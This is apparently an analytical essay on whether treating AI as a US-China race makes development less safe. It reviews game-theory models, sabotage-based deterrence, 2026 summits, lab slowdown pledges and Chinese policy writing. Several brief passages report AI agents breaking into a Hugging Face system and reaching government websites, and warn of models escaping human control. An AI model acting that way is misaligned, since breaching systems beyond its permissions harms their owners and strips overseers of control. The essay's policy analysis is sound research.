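Between those thresholds, the two states face a trust dilemma. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause is easier to sustain when losing seems less bad.

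Not every model supports the idea that hostility speeds up a race. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a rate g, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the risk is constant once capabilities pull ahead, the results depend on the rate at which disasters occur:

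- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, both restraint and racing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and racing at full speed is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If β rises to 1.5, so that each firm suffers more from the other's progress, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25. Restraint is then possible at a lower level of risk, because a race would be less profitable for both firms and they have more reason to avoid provoking one. Racing also remains stable, and β differs from e because these firms have no finish line or final winner. But the result shows that making a rival's success more painful does not necessarily lead to more speed.

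Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When firms can hide their newest models for a while, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a cheat. If developers can observe each other over time, rules that make them disclose their internal models could help slow a race.

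A race among American companies could be dangerous even without China. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Drawing on a scenario, Gan assumes that racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common limit on the computing power they use for research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 percent. Because the racing figures are assumptions, they are not evidence of how dangerous the real race is.

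The more useful result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026. Its audits could reduce risk, but they would not slow the labs, because each would still gain as much from speeding up. A federal law limiting the speed of development could bind every American lab, but not foreign competitors.

### The case for a lead

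Supporters of the race can reply that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. If American developers are two years ahead of China's, they can spend six months testing a model and still finish first, but with a two-month lead the same tests could make them lose the race. On this view, people who want AI rules should also want a larger American lead, and could use export controls to widen it without hurrying developers at home.

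Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as Δ is at least es, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without losing.

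With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can choose only 0.3. Doubling both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader's safety level unchanged, so an advocate who uses fear of China to win support for a larger lead may gain no safety.

A lead can also make the country behind more reckless. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, it will match a pause once the harm from losing control reaches 0.04 times the value of a safe win. The state behind will match a pause only once that harm reaches 3.1 times the value of a safe win. The leader may therefore want to pause when its rival would keep going because it sees a last chance to catch up.

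### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang say they think threats of sabotage could prevent a race for dominance. They expect that major powers would disable a rival's project to build superintelligence before it finished, because the rival could either lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

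Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' dangerous AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. States could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants. Missile strikes would be a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists in practice because data centres are hard to protect. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

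In the two-country example, deterrence might require only a small chance of sabotage. Suppose a careful country can disable a lone fast project and then win safely. At e = 0.6, a chance of sabotage above about 6 percent makes speed a worse choice than care. At e = 1, the chance has to be above about 22 percent. Deterrence could therefore work even between very hostile countries, if attacks hit the right project and didn't lead to war.

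Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause and nobody could yet verify that a rival had stopped. They also oppose trying to beat China to superintelligence. They fear that officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit chance of losing control, much as some Americans said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. They present AI as a matter of national security throughout, which shows that the security frame can also support an argument against racing.

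Other researchers doubt that the threats would work well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that cyberattacks may not stop a project. They find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though it might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence would probably slow progress but not stop it permanently. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

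### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US government commission on relations with China recommended that the US try to reach human-level AI first, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

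If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. America could avoid an attack if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. If America worked in secret, China would probably still notice the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, in which America had no spare time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the research, America loses its lead, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

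The race would also make it easier to lose control of AI. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if America kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over everyone else in the country, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither country gains by racing if the other holds back, so inspections that assured each that the other was holding back could prevent a race. But this result depends on the payoffs they chose. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if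 it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, it will go ahead.

Katzke and Futerman's criticism is stronger against people who expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world than against a senator who wants American companies to outsell Chinese companies in chips and software. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage, which a country could pursue without such a race.

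### Whether words change e

Each of these models assumes a value for e, or something like it, and derives the consequences, so none can show that talk of a race raises e. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist article had no measurable effect on Americans' support for military AI, but these models describe the choices of presidents and company executives, who may respond differently from the public.

Roussel and colleagues note that states act on the risks they perceive, and cite expert warnings, polls and new government safety institutes as signs that fear of losing control was growing. These signs concern the harm from a disaster, which is separate from the winner's advantage in their model. A president could come to fear both disaster and losing to China more, and the two changes would have opposite effects on the race.

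Most of the models also treat each country as one decision-maker. But companies choose their own speed, and the competitor they have in mind may be in the same city. They have also already cited competition with China in asking for fewer rules. Speeches about that competition could therefore increase the danger by weakening regulation, even if they changed no one's view of a Chinese victory.

Leaders may also talk about a race because they already fear losing one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. To separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of such events, researchers would need cases where leaders changed how they talked about a rival while the rival's abilities and plans stayed much the same.

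## How the United States and China have acted

The actions of the United States and China from 2024 to 2026 fit the fear that they are in a race, but only partly fit the fear that talk of a race rules out agreement. Both governments kept pushing for more capable AI and their own supply of chips. But their leaders also agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and two leading American developers promised to slow down while the White House was telling them to win the race.

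### Dominance and self-reliance

The US government's official aim since January 2025 has been global dominance in AI, and President Trump has cited that aim when resisting new limits. When he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence that framing AI as a competition blocked an agreement. But Trump also dislikes AI rules for other reasons. He had just told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. He might have refused new limits even if China had no AI industry.

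China has worked to replace American chips. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators largely agreed before the September summit that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This view suits Beijing, which wants Washington to loosen the controls. The controls of October 2022 may have sped up the drive for self-sufficiency, but it was already under way. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to replace imported components with domestic ones.

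Chinese companies did not rush to buy Nvidia's H200 chip when Washington partly loosened the controls in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue came from H200 sales in China, Roll Call reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's attempt to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is rough evidence that the controls were not the main reason for China's self-reliance, because if they had been, companies should have rushed to buy the chip once they were allowed to.

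However, Washington had banned a weaker Nvidia chip in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later, which gave Chinese buyers good reason to distrust any American supply. The controls could therefore keep encouraging self-reliance even after Washington relaxes them. To separate their effect from that of the older plans, researchers could compare Chinese investment in restricted chips with investment in simpler, unrestricted ones, before and after October 2022. A jump only in investment in restricted chips would suggest that the controls caused it.

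### The talks between Trump and Xi

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By then the United States had been restricting China's access to AI chips on security grounds for two years. The promise was easy to make, since neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and it included no way to check compliance. But it showed that the two governments could treat AI as a matter of national security and still agree on something.

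Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026:

| Meeting | Result on AI | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start official talks | Chips and export controls |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents to report |
| Shenzhen, November | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions | Whether China describes the promise in the same way |

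The May summit set up a board to manage trade, but it appears to leave out AI, advanced chips and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency in New York a few days before the September summit. Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating.

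The incident channel could do this if it works. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers during a test. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate, unless someone in Washington quickly explained what had happened. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, details of who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert still had not been made public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

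Bessent also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would come closer to the rules safety advocates want, but developers in either country could ignore what their government learned.

The two governments have sometimes described their agreements differently. In September the White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. The difference in November was more serious. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence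 on AI, which doesn't mention the armed forces. In it, Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

Trump has been inconsistent too. At the summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026). He may see a deal with Xi as different from a global rule, but he has not explained what the guardrails would be.

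On November 16, three days before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The presidents still met, which counts against the idea that treating AI as a contest makes all agreement impossible.

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have so far reached agreements about accidents and weapons, but none of these would make either country develop AI more slowly or let an official stop a dangerous release. Bessent said that the promise about military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

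### The companies' slowdown

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down without any promise from their Chinese rivals, so their pledges are a better test of whether competition with China makes restraint impossible. In his September 12 essay, Dario Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators access from inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment, according to Lau and colleagues.

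OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Altman had told the UN Security Council that week that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. In March 2025 the company had invoked China in every proposal it sent to the White House, but evidently it could still decide to wait when it had safety concerns about its own models.

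The slowdown may be slight. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. The company says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, but outsiders don't know how fast it would have released models otherwise. The pledges also set no verifiable limit on speed.

These companies probably put some of the pressure on each other. The New York Times reported in late September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside staff warnings that model tests were poorly supervised, to avoid delaying releases, according to Lau and colleagues. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

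Cooperation between American companies faces legal and political objections. Four paying users of AI products filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Politically, restraint may suit companies that are already ahead. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argued that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but should not use it as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. A law covering every large developer would answer the antitrust complaint better than a private promise, and it could limit the leaders' advantage if it gave smaller companies lighter duties.

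### Chinese warnings and plans for a law

Chinese official writing on the danger from AI became much more direct in 2026. On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, put online *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally"), an essay signed 青原 (Qing Yuan). 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

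Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the warning in the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slower development. These readings can both be right, because the warning makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to discuss but does not require Chinese companies to do anything.

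The same essay supports part of the fear about the security frame. Its author accuses "individual countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter and repeatedly imposing export controls. The author says this has reduced trust between the major powers and led to little progress on military AI or joint risk assessment. Beijing has an obvious interest in blaming the controls, and three days later Xi discussed AI safety with the president who had just tightened them. But Chinese officials who want to refuse joint testing can cite the controls, whether or not they are the real reason.

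Chinese warnings about AI can also serve the rivalry. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026), treated the incident as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. It also criticized Europe for discouraging innovation with overly strict regulation. It called for speeding up governance while continuing to develop AI.

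On November 3 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported. China already had binding rules for developers. Since August 2023, companies offering the public AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment, though much of it concerns political content. These rules weaken the argument, often made by American opponents of regulation, that Chinese competitors are free of such burdens, but it is not yet known whether the new law would require tests for loss of control.

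### Whether China is racing toward the same goal

Much of the argument about a race depends on what China is trying to build. If it wants AI in every factory and hospital, it is competing on cost and on how quickly people adopt the technology, rather than on how quickly its best models improve, as it would be if it wanted to build the first superintelligence.

Sceptics of the idea that China is racing the United States on AI, such as Transformer, point mainly to China's official strategy of spreading existing AI through the economy. A later Qiushi article, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair global system of AI governance together"), likewise stresses AI's value to the "real economy" and the need to give companies room to experiment. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and a government short of advanced chips might sensibly prefer to use the few it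 has on applications.

People who think China is racing can point to its companies. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the eventual aim.

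The two sides are partly talking about different people. The Chinese government can put factories first while Zhipu works on a model that trains its successor, just as the United States has both senators who want to sell more chips and researchers who want to build superintelligence. It is much harder to know what the Chinese government would do if a Chinese company came close to building superintelligence. It might hurry the company along, or take control of the project because it feared losing control of the model.

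How much a testing rule would set back the United States depends on China's aims and progress in AI. If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, a month of testing in California is unlikely to decide the contest. If Chinese companies are close behind on self-improving AI, a month's delay matters more, but so does an agreement with Beijing, because a model that escaped from a Chinese lab would endanger Americans too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. Negotiators could start with those risks, even if the two countries want different things from AI.

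### Plans for agreement among more countries

Other governments are trying to bring both rivals into a wider agreement. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Burnham argued for the agreement on grounds of safety rather than which of them leads.

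China could probably accept the principle of human control, since Xi had asked for it in Shenzhen 11 days earlier. Independent checks would be harder for both countries to accept, because a foreign inspector might learn how their best models work. Trump's opposition to global rules is another obstacle. The proposal may also delay rules in Britain, because Burnham has indicated, according to Business Quarter, that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

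In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". An American official who proposes a safety treaty alongside new export controls will have to convince such countries that the two are separate.

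*Qiushi* suggests starting with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council starts with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for checking that governments keep their promises. Disaster relief would be easier to agree on, but negotiators would learn very little from it about inspecting a frontier model.

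### Separating the frame from other causes

None of the events of 2024 to 2026 isolates the effect of framing AI rules as national security or competition with China, because other pressures would push developers to hurry even if no politician mentioned a race. These include rivalry between two large powers, the money to be made from AI and the rapid improvement of the models. On January 20, 2025, for example, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose ability and low cost startled American developers. Trump issued his order on AI dominance three days later. If an American company shortened its tests that February, it could have been responding to the president or to DeepSeek.

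OpenAI paused training in September 2026, on the last day of Xi's visit to Washington. Trump showed Xi "unusual warmth" during the visit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but OpenAI more likely paused because its agents had reached American government websites, an incident that became public that same day. The timing of the pause is therefore weak evidence that friendlier language slowed the race.

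A better study would start with a change in official language that did not coincide with a new model, a new export control or an accident. Researchers could then measure how much developers spent on safety, how long they tested each model and how soon they released it, and compare American companies with others that the change did not concern. Suppose American developers test each model for an average of 60 days before a speech about beating China and 40 days afterwards, while European developers go from 60 days to 50. The European figures suggest how much testing times would have fallen without the speech, so the speech may account for about 10 of the 20 days lost in the United States.

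Even this estimate would be wrong if something else had affected only the American companies, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to make it. Internal records would be more direct evidence. A memo in which an executive cites China as the reason for ending a test early would show that the argument is used inside a company, but not whether the executive would otherwise have found another reason to cut it short. Researchers could also check whether the Chinese government raises spending on frontier models, or relaxes its rules for developers, after an American speech that comes with no new controls.
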